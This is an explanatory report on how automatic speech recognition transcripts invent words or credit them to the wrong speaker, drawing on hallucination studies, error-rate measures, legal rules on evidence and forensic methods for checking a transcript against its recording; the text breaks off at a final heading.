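# Machine Transcripts as Evidence and the Misattribution of Speech to Real People

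## What a machine transcript is and what it is used for

A machine transcript is text that software produces from recorded or live speech. The technology is called automatic speech recognition, or ASR. Dictation programs and television captions have used it for years, and people now also use it to transcribe police interviews, court hearings, medical appointments, social workers' home visits, disciplinary meetings and press interviews. Someone later reads the transcript to find out what a particular person said. The reader often was not in the room, and may make a decision about that person based on the text.

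Most mistakes in a machine transcript, such as a misspelt street name, do little harm. Misattribution is more serious because it credits a person with words they did not say. Either the software made the words up or somebody else spoke them. Human note-takers and court stenographers have always made this mistake too, but software produces far more text than they could, and it can do so without anyone listening.

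### From sound to file

Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a public record on the UK government's website, describes a working transcription system. Adult social care staff record a conversation on a council device, with the person's verbal consent. The recording, or source audio, goes to the vendor's servers, where speech recognition software from Deepgram (or OpenAI's Whisper, as a fallback) turns it into text. An OpenAI language model then writes a summary. The staff member receives the transcript and summary, corrects them and pastes the result into the council's case management system as official case notes. The project allows for up to 6,000 hours of conversation a year.

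Some information is lost during recording, because a microphone can't capture nods or pointing and picks up distant voices poorly. When the Irish Courts Service tested a transcription system on hearings from around the country, poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). Recordings can also capture private conversations. *On the record* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, describes a hypothetical case in which two managers stay on a call after a meeting to discuss a colleague's performance. The transcription tool is still running and sends the full text to everyone who attended, including the colleague.

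Next, a speech recognition model takes in the sound and produces a likely sequence of words. For long recordings, the usual method is to cut the audio into clips, typically under 30 seconds, and process each one separately. In *VIBEVOICE-ASR Technical Report*, a Microsoft Research paper, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that each clip loses the sentences around it, which a model needs in order to choose between words that sound alike. The model can drop words at this stage, especially when two people talk at once. It can also add text that corresponds to nothing in the source audio, which is called a hallucination.

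Speaker labelling, which engineers call diarization, assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. One common method, which Peng and colleagues used to prepare their training data, converts overlapping 1.5-second windows of sound into lists of numbers that characterise the voice. The software then groups similar lists together and treats each group as one speaker. A person or another program then has to decide that "Speaker 2" is the defendant. The software can put a single line in the wrong group, or a whole group can be given the wrong name, so that everything that person said is attributed to someone else.

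In older systems, separate programs do the recognition, labelling and timing, and a failure in one spoils the output of the rest. Newer models do all three together, which removes the handover between programs. Peng and colleagues at Microsoft built one that handles an hour of audio in a single pass, and *LongCap* (2026), a paper on describing long recordings, mentions another that takes 90 minutes. These models still make mistakes. The Microsoft model, for example, tends to transcribe only the dominant voice when people speak over each other.

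What happens next depends on the kind of text the user wants, as an invented home visit shows. A social worker, Ms Carr, asks Mr Hale how he is sleeping. "I'm not, er, I'm not sleeping great," he answers. "Not since, since Mum died." His sister Joan says, "He's given up, honestly." Ms Carr asks what he has given up, and Mr Hale replies, "The allotment. She means the allotment."

A verbatim transcript keeps all of these words, including the "er" and the false starts, under the right names. It still leaves out tone, so a reader cannot tell whether Joan was worried or teasing.

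In a tidied transcript, Mr Hale says, "I'm not sleeping great. Not since Mum died." This version is easier to read, but it omits his stumble before he mentions his mother. Tidying is a respectable practice when the editor discloses it. The published transcript of a 2025 research seminar by Kikuchi and Greaves (2025), in *Using AI to Transform EDI Research*, includes a notice that the text has been "lightly edited for readability" and a reference to the recording. Software that tidies speech while transcribing it may not add such a notice.

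An AI-generated note is a summary that a language model writes from the transcript. Here it might read, "Mr Hale reports poor sleep since his mother's death and has given up his allotment." That is fair and useful, but it is hardly in his words, and it does not mention Joan, who introduced the phrase "given up". A slightly worse summary would read, "Mr Hale has given up since his mother's death." Both are fluent, and someone who opens the file a year later would need the transcript to tell which is right and the audio to be sure of the transcript.

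Many tools put the summary into a template. Slator's *UK Confirms Trial of AI Transcription in Courts and Doctors Surgeries* describes Minute, the UK government's transcription tool, which combines speaker labelling with a range of templates for local government. A template organises the summary, but a heading such as "Risks" also creates an expectation of text beneath it, even if nobody spoke about risk.

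A person is then supposed to review the draft. Newcastle requires its practitioners to check and correct the transcript before they file anything. A reviewer who was present can restore what the software left out and delete what it made up, but can also add things from memory or just skim the draft. Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, Parker (2026) warns in *Scribe and prejudice?* that the consequences could be serious if staff do not review the output properly.

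Filing a transcript makes it part of an official record and gives it a responsible author. It also tends to leave the text without its audio, because the file is kept longer than the recording. Newcastle's vendor deletes its copy within 120 days, while the council keeps case records for as long as its statutory schedules require.

### Who relies on these texts

Probation staff in England and Wales used a tool named Justice Transcribe to summarise over 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*. More than 12,000 probation officers now have the tool. An earlier release, the ministry's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), put the total at 1.2 million on 29 July, so it grew by roughly 300,000 in under seven weeks. The count comes from the tool's usage logs and does not measure how accurate the summaries were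 or how much officers changed them.

The same ministry has rolled out a version for judges across the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, where it turns spoken evidence, arguments and decisions into case notes and hearing records. The ministry is also piloting a tool that drafts notes from recorded interviews for pre-sentence reports, which judges read before sentencing.

Doctors have adopted the technology even faster. Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) reports that 70% of physicians in the University of California, San Francisco health system were using AI scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) found that nearly all eligible physicians in another large academic health network had adopted them. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 English and Scottish local authorities and found widespread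 use of AI scribes. Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care* attributes this to tight budgets, staff shortages and paperwork.

There is evidence that police, employers and newsrooms use machine transcripts, but no comparable count of that use. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes in England and Wales, have a joint procedure that covers AI transcription. Linklaters writes for employers who already turn on AI transcription tools by default. TechRadar's *What is Otter.ai?* (2025) calls one commercial product the favourite of journalists.

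Some readers receive machine-generated text without asking for it. According to a lecture on family justice published in April (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), court documents in England and Wales "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools.

### Four standings

How much a mistake matters depends on what the text counts as.

A machine transcript may serve only as a reading aid that helps a judge or jury follow a recording. The recording remains the evidence and prevails if the two differ. The Irish Courts Service has given its tool a similar role. Judges and staff may use it to find a passage in a five-hour sitting, but a spokesman told TheStory.ie that users should not rely on the output without checking it against the original audio. A false line in a reading aid does little damage as long as people check it against the recording.

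A text becomes evidence in its own right when a party offers it to prove what somebody said and nobody plays a recording, perhaps because none survives. A social worker's case note in a family court can be used this way, as can the transcript of a grievance meeting. Linklaters warns that an employer may have to disclose such a transcript to the other side in later litigation.

An official record is the text that the law accepts as the account of a proceeding, and appeal judges work from it. It usually has to be a certified transcript, which an authorised person has attested is correct. In an order of 22 May 2026, Judge Timothy McEvoy of the Fairfax County Circuit Court in Virginia wrote that the uncertified machine transcripts the court had begun to supply to parties were for information only. Nobody could rely on them unless all parties agreed and the court made a further order. Reason's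 *Court Refuses to Release Auto-Generated Transcript in Justin Fairfax Child Custody Trial* reproduces the order. In Canada, a man who represented himself used uncertified AI-generated transcripts of his trial in an appeal. Schmitz (2026), in *Appeal tossed over AI-faked transcript*, reports that opposing counsel found multiple inaccuracies in them and that the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal threw out the appeal.

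The line between certified and uncertified text is moving, though. On 4 December 2026 the Texas Supreme Court held that state law does not require certified court reporters to prepare transcripts of depositions, the sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial. A trial court had struck out a transcript prepared with the software Skribe.ai. According to ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026), Texas courts may no longer impose a blanket ban on such software for depositions. In England and Wales, contracted providers produce transcripts of Crown Court trials, and the Ministry of Justice has announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could meet the accuracy standards for those transcripts.

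Most machine text is never used in court. It is kept as an archived document in a case file, a medical record or a newspaper's archive, where people consult it years later for purposes its author never had in mind. Nobody disputes its accuracy at the time, because there is no hearing. But an archived document can later become evidence, as the note on Mr Hale would if it were archived in March and his family ended up in court in October.

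### Recordings, accounts and two legal terms

A recording preserves the sound of a conversation. A transcript or note is an account of it, and anyone who doubts that account can check it only against the recording or with the people who were there. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE gives an example in Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (2026). A local authority relies on a parent's reported suicidal thoughts to show that the legal threshold for a care case is met, and the parent answers, "I didn't say that." Without the audio, the court has lost its best means of finding out whether the parent said it.

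Authentication means showing that an item of evidence is what the party offering it claims it is. In US federal courts, *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* requires "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is, which is well short of proof. The New York State Unified Court System's *9.01. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence; In General* sets a similar requirement and applies it expressly to evidence of a conversation. The evidence needed to authenticate a machine transcript depends largely on what the party claims. A technician can vouch that a certain program produced the text from a certain file, but can do little to show that the words are Mr Hale's. For that, the party needs someone who heard him or who has compared the text with the audio.

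Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of its content. Mr Hale's remark about his sleep is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that he sleeps badly, but not if the lawyer only wants to show that Ms Carr had been told of a problem, because the remark then matters whether or not it was true. Courts distrust hearsay because the speaker was not under oath and the other side could not question him when he spoke. Jurisdictions differ a good deal in how far they restrict it. A machine transcript adds a difficulty because the court must also ask whether Mr Hale made the remark at all, and lawyers cannot cross-examine the software.

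### Words invented, altered and moved

Words can be misattributed to a person in three ways. In the first, the system invents the words. Research by the Ada Lovelace Institute found a real social-work case in which an AI-generated summary said a person had expressed suicidal ideation when they had not. The equivalent in Mr Hale's file would be a line about thoughts of ending his life, when the conversation had been about an allotment.

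Transcription software can also get words wrong. If it drops "not" when Mr Hale says he is not sleeping great, the transcript will show him saying that he is. Such errors are hard to spot because the speaker, the subject and the moment are all correct. Even a one-word error can decide a case. In the United States, a suspect who tells the police "I might want a lawyer" is in a much weaker legal position than one who says "I want a lawyer". *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel* (Patrice, 2026) reports a case in which an AI error bore on the right to a lawyer until a human judge corrected it.

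A transcript can also put one person's real words under another person's name. The usual measure of accuracy, word error rate, ignores speaker labels, so a transcript with every line under the wrong name could still get a perfect score. On 23 July 2026 Judge Paul Felix, deciding an appeal in Indiana over a fatal drug overdose, added a footnote about errors of this kind in the official transcript. He thought they looked like the work of generative AI, according to 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*. Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged*, a blog post from a company that sells transcription services, reports that the transcript attributed statements by the prosecution and the defendant to others, including the trial court and the bailiff. Felix could still decide the appeal, but for two of the three errors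 he wrote only that the words were "presumably" those of the speaker he named.

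## How transcripts gain words nobody said and credit them to the wrong speaker

A modern speech recogniser consists mainly of an encoder, which converts sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which converts those numbers into text one word or piece of a word at a time. Most research on invented words concerns OpenAI's Whisper, which has this design. Whisper came out in 2022, and anyone can download and run it for free.

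At each step the decoder gives every possible next word a probability. It uses both the sound and the words it has already produced:

P(next word | words so far, sound)

Suppose a man says "I caught the b—" and a door slams. The sound limits the next word to those beginning with b, and the words so far make "bus" far likelier than "bishop". The guess is probably right, and people in noisy rooms guess in much the same way. But if the sound carries no information, only the other half is left:

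P(next word | words so far)

Whisper's decoder is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, traces the words Whisper invents to this decoder, which keeps producing fluent text when the acoustic evidence is weak or absent because its training rewarded fluent text. OpenAI similarly explains, in a statement quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, that the models mix predicting the next word with transcribing the audio.

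The decoder also has no word for silence, so it can leave a pause blank only by ending the text, which Whisper does badly. Developers have trained several newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the hallucinations. Zolkepli argues that this filtering leaves the new models with almost no examples in which the correct transcript is blank.

Some systems give the decoder the text of each clip as context for the next, so errors caused by bad audio in one clip can carry over into the following one. Vishnoi, Khurana and colleagues found that this sometimes happened in the system they built to transcribe police body-camera audio, and they switched the feature off (*Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence*, 2026).

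### Unclear speech and helpful corrections

When the sound is poor but audible, the decoder tends to pick real words that roughly fit. Lauren Harrington, a linguist at the University of York, gave the House of Lords several examples. For a 2022 conference paper, she and two colleagues ran commercial recognisers on a mobile phone recording of a conversation in a noisy pub. Harrington recounts in *The use of transcripts in the criminal courts* that one system turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj" and another turned "dragon curry" into "drug coverage".

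Strictly, neither is a hallucination, because somebody did say something at that moment. "Nicki Minaj" is harmless because any reader can see that it is wrong, but "drug coverage" is more worrying in a police file. The recognisers are several years old, so the example doesn't show how often current ones fail, but current ones still go wrong in the same way. Harrington gives a later example from clearer speech. A speaker broke off mid-word, saying "He does a cooki- he does cooking now", and the software produced "He does a cookie. He is cooking now."

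The language model that then tidies or summarises the transcript usually receives only text. Suppose the microphone had lost one word of Joan's remark about Mr Hale, so that the transcript read "He's given, honestly." A model told to tidy the text might well add "up". That would be right, but "given in" and "given notice" fit just as well, and the tidied line would no longer show that a word was missing. OpenAI's current developer guide suggests using a text model to fix misspelt names, and advises developers to check the corrections against the original audio to make sure the speaker's meaning hasn't changed.

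The same guide says developers can supply keywords that they expect to hear, but warns them to check that this does not make unspoken terms appear in the transcript. If a police officer lists the suspects' names and the drugs in a case, the software is more likely to spell them correctly, but perhaps also more likely to insert them where nobody said them.

Some newer models accept audio directly and answer questions about it. *HalluAudio*, a 2026 test of such models, includes a clip of white noise with the question "What does the speaker say in the recording?" Of the eleven models whose answers the paper prints, six invented a sentence and only one correctly reported white noise. This is a single clip chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't give a failure rate. But the question implies that somebody spoke, as does any request to summarise what a client said.

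### The 2023 experiment on Whisper

The best-known study of the problem, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), used recorded interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

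The researchers looked for hallucinations by comparing two runs on the same audio, because invented text tended to change between runs while correct text stayed the same. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added text about softened butter in a large mixing bowl, while the May transcript added text about dipping sticks in egg wash. A program picked out segments where the two runs differed by several words and the machine transcript was longer than a human one, and the researchers checked those by hand.

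Of the segments tested, 187 (1.4%) had confirmed hallucinations. Across the two runs, these segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% of which contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or illness, or a fake website address. One speaker had described a boy who was going to take an umbrella. Whisper's transcript added a "terror knife" and a claim that he had killed a number of people. The true total was probably higher than 187, because the method missed any hallucination that was identical in both runs.

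Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, against 1.2% for the comparison group, and the gap remained when the researchers matched the groups by age, education and other characteristics. Pauses are a likely reason. On average, 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the others, and hallucinations were more likely in segments with more such audio. This fits the explanation that the decoder keeps producing text when it has no sound to guide it.

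The 1.4% rate is for segments that averaged ten seconds, and an hour contains 360 of those. If the same rate applied throughout, an hour-long transcript would contain about five hallucinations, and fewer than one transcript in a hundred would have none. This may be why people who read whole transcripts gave much higher figures. Fortune (2024) reported that a University of Michigan researcher had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected, and that an engineer had found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcription. Both figures are recollections rather than results from controlled studies.

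Whisper improved within months. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because they had chosen segments that had already failed, and an intermittent fault will appear less often when the same segments are run again. They also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. I doubt that segments chosen because Whisper failed on them are a fair test of other services, and later research has found hallucinations in other companies' models.

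### Recordings with no speech in them

Hallucinations are hard to identify in recordings of speech, because a strange phrase may be a bad mishearing. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, avoided this problem by using recordings without speech. They ran 301,317 files of traffic, animals, machinery, static and silence through Whisper large-v3. The correct transcript was blank for every file, but Whisper transcribed words in 40.3% of them.

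"Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the hallucinations, and others credited subtitle writers, which suggests that Whisper learned these phrases from online videos. A reader will notice that "thanks for watching" doesn't belong in a police interview. But the hallucinations also included "okay", "I'm sorry" and "I'm not sure what I'm doing here", which a suspect or patient might easily say.

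The length of a clip affected hallucination more than the kind of sound in it. Whisper hallucinated on 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of 30-second clips, and the same sound often produced different text when the researchers cut it to a different length. They also added noise before or after 80 spoken sentences that Whisper had transcribed perfectly. With 30 seconds of noise, 44.5% of the transcripts contained hallucinations. Most of these hallucinations were loops, in which the software repeats a phrase over and over.

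A common remedy is a voice detector, which removes the parts of a recording without speech before the recogniser runs. In the same study, a good detector cut the share of files with hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%. But detectors can also remove real speech. The one Vishnoi and colleagues used in the body-camera project missed 23% of the speech.

### What has improved since

OpenAI has been replacing Whisper. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) reports that a new OpenAI model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) describes a further generation of models, which the company released in July 2026. OpenAI will shut down its hosted version of Whisper on 26 February 2027.

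That will not remove the copies of Whisper that other people run. Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper large-v3 a month, and found that it still produced words on 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise. Additional training reduced this to 2.4%. The training had to include both clips with no speech and clips in which somebody really says "thank you for watching". Other developers had earlier trained a model on only the clips without speech. It hallucinated less, but recovered 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original.

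Other companies' recognisers have the same fault. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including three from Nvidia, on real recordings of companies' calls with investors. Human annotators found hallucinations in 21.4% to 43.8% of the clips, depending on the model. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose clips on which the models disagreed. All seven models inserted "okay" and "yeah" where nobody had said them, and six inserted "yes". An invented "yeah" or "yes" after a question such as "Did you hit him?" would read as a confession.

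The latest systems hallucinate very rarely on easier audio. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports a rate of 0.014% on English test sets for four recognisers that use a large language model as the decoder, and 0.3% to 0.4% on speech that switches between languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found consistently low rates on parliamentary speeches for two models of a similar type, but up to 20% on noisier telephone calls.

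Recording quality seems to explain much of this spread. Zolkepli searched several audio collections for obvious hallucinations and found them in 0.05% of parliamentary clips, 2.94% of clips from meetings with distant microphones and 54.7% of noisy YouTube clips. A recording made on a social worker's phone on a kitchen table is probably closer in quality to the meetings than to the parliaments.

### Word error rate

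Vendors usually advertise a different figure, the word error rate. To calculate it, a tester compares the machine transcript with a correct one and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (added words):

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

In a 484-word passage from the body-camera project, the software got 84 words wrong, left out 46 and added 27. Those 157 errors amount to an error rate of 32.4%. Current products do far better on standard tests. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* gives an error rate of 3.31% for OpenAI's newest model, 0.7 percentage points lower than the previous one. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average of 5.2% across 60 languages.

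The word error rate formula gives every word equal weight. Suppose a suspect speaks 1,000 words, including "I did not go back to the flat", and the software's only mistake is to drop the "not". The word error rate is 1/1,000, or 0.1%, which almost any buyer would consider very good, yet the transcript now has the suspect admitting that he went back. If the software had instead kept the "not" and left out five "ums", the error rate would have been five times higher, but the meaning would not have changed.

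Transcripts with low word error rates can also contain invented words. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in clips with rates as low as 6.25%. The rate cannot be calculated for clips without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts how often the software produces any text from such clips.

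### Words under the wrong name

Speaker labelling has its own measure, the diarization error rate, which counts time instead of words. *Diarization Error Decomposition Under Pause Annotation Ambiguity* (2026) gives the standard formula:

Diarization error rate = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech

Missed speech is talk that the software treats as silence. A false alarm is when the software detects speech but nobody is talking, and speaker confusion is talk that it credits to the wrong person.

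If software transcribes an hour of speech from two brothers and its only mistake is to swap them for 40 seconds, its error rate is 40/3,600, or about 1.1%. That is about a tenth of the best score when *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla et al., 2025) tested five systems on 196.6 hours of audio, which was 11.2%. But people can say about 100 words in 40 seconds, so one brother could admit in that time that he took their mother's bank card, and the transcript would credit the admission to the other.

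A high error rate can also look worse than it is. Lanzendörfer and colleagues found that missed speech was the largest source of error, but the gaps averaged about a third of a second and fell mostly at the edges of longer stretches of talk. Many of these gaps would make no difference to a reader. However, a short "no" lasts not much longer than the average gap, and the scoring excluded a quarter-second margin around the boundaries of each stretch.

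Before calculating this rate, the tester matches each of the software's labels to the real speaker it fits best, so the rate, like the word error rate, does not measure whether the names are right.

The worst speaker error in an interview is confusing the person asking with the person answering. Interviewers often state an allegation so that the other person can respond, and if the transcript credits those words to the person answering, the allegation can read like an admission. *Speaker Role and Language Diarization for Analyzing Multilingual Interviews* (2026) counts this mistake in its version of the formula.

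The software must also match words to speakers. Vishnoi and colleagues used a common method, which takes each word's start and end times and assigns the word to the speaker whose stretch of talk overlaps it most. If a word overlaps nobody's talk, it goes to the nearest speaker in time, within a set limit. This helps when the timings are slightly off, but it can also credit a speaker with a word that the recogniser invented during a pause.

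One system credited 9.7% of words to the wrong speaker. Its diarization error rate was 44.7%, made up of 23.0% missed speech, 14.0% false alarms and 7.7% speaker confusion. The test used only eight recordings, lasting 31 minutes in total. Some came from television and Parliament instead of police cameras, but the results still suggest that street recordings are hard to transcribe.

The software sometimes miscounts the speakers. *Toward accurate speaker inventories for online speaker diarization* (2026) distinguishes merges, which leave too few speakers, from splits, which leave too many. A split is usually easy to repair, because someone can give both labels the same name. A merge puts two people's words under one label, and someone can separate them only by using the audio or the sense of the conversation.

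Overlapping speech makes it harder to transcribe words and credit them to the right speaker. It took up about 13% of the telephone calls that Lanzendörfer and colleagues used, 16% of the English meetings and 19% of the Mandarin ones. Software that allows only one speaker at a time must miss at least one person in those stretches. Harrington has seen recognisers omit overlapping speech entirely, along with the remarks on either side of it, even when a human listener could hear the words easily.

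### Accents, dialects and individual voices

Average scores also hide large differences between speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine recognisers on about 43,000 recorded sentences. For part of the test, Americans of different ethnicities read the same sentences aloud, so vocabulary could not explain the results. All nine recognisers made the most errors with Black speakers.

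The most accurate model tested, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Whisper large-v3 had a much narrower gap, with rates of 10.25% and 9.42%. Whisper is fairer by that measure, but Qwen was still more accurate for Black speakers. The researchers found no sign that decoders trained on huge amounts of written English widened the racial gap.

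Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, worse than two smaller versions of Whisper. About half of the errors were added words. It inserted 9.6 for every 100 words these speakers said, compared with about one for speakers with American accents. Most of the additions were repetition loops or grammatical filler, but roughly 9% changed the meaning. "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The five recognisers that used large language models as decoders added fewer than 3.1 words per 100.

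Pauses can widen the gap in accuracy between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest Whisper model made 4.2 times as many errors with African accents, while its results for Canadian accents hardly changed.

Harrington found that features of West Yorkshire English, a British regional variety, also led to errors such as "it's bitter cutting chocolate stuff", where the speaker had said "it's a bit cut and chop with staff". Differences between individual speakers can matter just as much. Whisper large-v3 gets fewer than 2% of words wrong on a standard test of clearly read English, but in a study that Harrington describes, Whisper's error rate was 30% for one speaker who mumbled.

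## Checking a transcript against its recording

Somebody has to listen to the recording to determine whether Mr Hale said the words that a particular transcript attributes to him, because an error rate cannot settle that. People are worse at this kind of listening than they expect.

Richard Rhodes, a director of the Forensic Voice Centre, a British speech laboratory, once transcribed a recording in which the police thought the speakers were discussing drug weights. The speakers were talking about how much they could lift in the gym. The officers heard the same sounds as Rhodes, but they were expecting talk of drugs. Harrington, who passed the example on to the House of Lords, says such errors are not uncommon in police transcripts.

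### How a suggested wording changes what people hear

Listeners combine the sounds with what they expect to hear, and they rely more on expectation when the sounds are less distinct. Those who have just read a suggested wording are more likely to hear it, an effect psychologists call priming.

In *'Assisting' listeners to hear words that aren't there* (2018), Helen Fraser, a linguist at the University of Melbourne, measured the effect with a phrase she had made up. She used one minute of a very poor covert recording from a murder trial. Her 76 participants, all native English speakers with average or better hearing, first transcribed it without help. One wrote "Adelaide bank account", and another 19 wrote just "bank account".

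Fraser then asked 37 of them to listen for "Adelaide bank account", which she had chosen because a few syllables vaguely suggested it. Twenty-five said they definitely heard the phrase and the other 12 thought they did. Thirty of the 37 transcribed the recording again, and 24 wrote the phrase in full. The suggestion also affected a different part of the recording, where 11 of the 30 now wrote "bank", compared with only two of the original 76 beforehand.

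The other 39 participants listened for "At the start we made a pact". The phrase came from the police transcript and had played a crucial role in the guilty verdict, although Fraser's earlier research had found it inaccurate. Nobody had heard it unprompted, but 11 of the 39 now heard it where the police had placed it. The weaker result suggests that a wording must roughly fit the sounds before most people accept it. Speech recognisers produce wordings that roughly fit the sounds, so their mistakes are likely to be persuasive.

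Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, tested whether a second suggestion would undo the first. They played 50 Australian students part of a 1994 emergency call in which a New Zealander, David Bain, reported finding his family dead. Before Bain's 2009 retrial for the murders, a police officer thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing on the call. Experts on both sides agreed that he was wrong, the court kept those four seconds from the jury, and the jury acquitted Bain.

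None of the students heard the phrase unprompted, but about half did once the researchers suggested it. The researchers also suggested "I can't breathe", which fits the sounds better. Of the students who received this suggestion first, 84% accepted it, compared with 68% of those who had already read the officer's version. Listeners who are offered two rival transcripts are therefore still influenced by the wrong one.

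In an earlier experiment with 190 people and the same call, reported in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) found that many kept hearing the officer's phrase after seeing evidence against it. The phrase also affected whether they thought the caller was guilty. All of these recordings were much less clear than a typical interview or home visit, where listeners have less to fill in from their expectations.

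### The procedure

When Harrington gave her evidence, the UK's Forensic Science Regulator did not require forensic transcribers to show that their methods worked. Each laboratory has developed its own methods, but these have a lot in common. *Towards improving transcripts of audio recordings in the criminal justice system* (Harrington, 2024) surveyed 28 forensic practitioners, most of them in Europe. None used speech recognition to write their transcripts, so anyone checking a machine transcript has to adapt the practitioners' methods slightly.

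The checker first secures the original audio file, then works from a copy. A checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, will later show whether anyone has altered it. Roughly half of the practitioners at least sometimes clean up a recording to reduce noise, but several said they still relied mainly on the original.

The checker then plays the passage on good headphones and writes down what they hear before reading the machine transcript. Only one of the 28 practitioners consulted an existing transcript from the start, compared with a fifth of respondents in a survey about six years earlier.

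Many laboratories also withhold case details from the transcriber until a draft exists. Some practitioners object because context can help. Someone who knows that a recording comes from an aircraft cockpit, for example, will recognise more of the technical terms. A common compromise is to reveal the relevant facts in stages and note when the transcriber learned each one.

A second person makes another draft without seeing the first. Of the 20 practitioners who work in teams, 13 usually do this, while the other seven pass a single draft along for correction. Passing a draft along is quicker, but it primes the second listener to hear the first one's mistakes. There is little evidence on which method is more accurate. In a German police test that Harrington describes, groups of experts did better than experts working alone, but only two groups took part. To save time, some laboratories make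 independent drafts only of the unclear or disputed stretches. One person transcribes the clear stretches and a colleague checks them.

The checkers then compare their drafts with each other and with the machine transcript, and replay every passage where the versions differ. It helps to do this on a later day. One practitioner described going back to a draft and questioning how they had heard the words.

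Some passages will remain unclear, and the transcript should mark them, which software often fails to do. For *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026), Harrington, Wormald and Buckley ran a version of Whisper on about 65 minutes of well-recorded speech from 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. The three linguists could not make out 69 passages. The software wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap.

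People are more inclined to leave words out. In *Transcription in noise*, Harrington (2026) asked 135 members of the public to transcribe short clips. They got 84.4% of the words right in mild noise and 49.4% in heavy noise, and the share of their errors that were missing words rose from 57% to 73%.

Half of the practitioners in the survey mark unintelligible speech with an ellipsis, which a reader could easily mistake for a pause. A label such as "[about three syllables unintelligible]" is clearer.

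Speaker labels need a separate check. The checker can find a passage where each person's identity is certain, then listen to every change of speaker and compare the voices with those passages. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians described AI-generated notes that attributed a spouse's transplant status to the patient. A check of the words alone might well miss such an error, since someone in the room did have a transplant.

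Every correction goes into a log, with the time in the recording, the old and new versions and the name of the person who made the change. An entry for Mr Hale's file might record that the words "given up", at 14 minutes 32 seconds, were reassigned from Mr Hale to his sister, and that both listeners agreed. Anyone who doubts the change can play that part of the recording.

Finally, the checkers report the limits of their work. They describe the quality of the recording, what they knew about the case and when they learned it, and which passages are still in doubt. Forensic experts also state that their transcript is an interpretation, which they may revise if they receive further information.

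Rhodes estimates that indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its own length to transcribe, so an hour of it could take someone two or three working weeks. Harrington and colleagues put ordinary transcription at four to ten times the length of the audio. Even at four times, transcribing the 6,000 hours of conversation that Newcastle's project allows for each year would take 24,000 hours.

Correcting a machine transcript is faster than typing a new one if the error rate is below about 30%, according to *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025). Most organisations are therefore likely to have someone correct the machine's draft, even though that means reading it first.

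### What reviewers overlook

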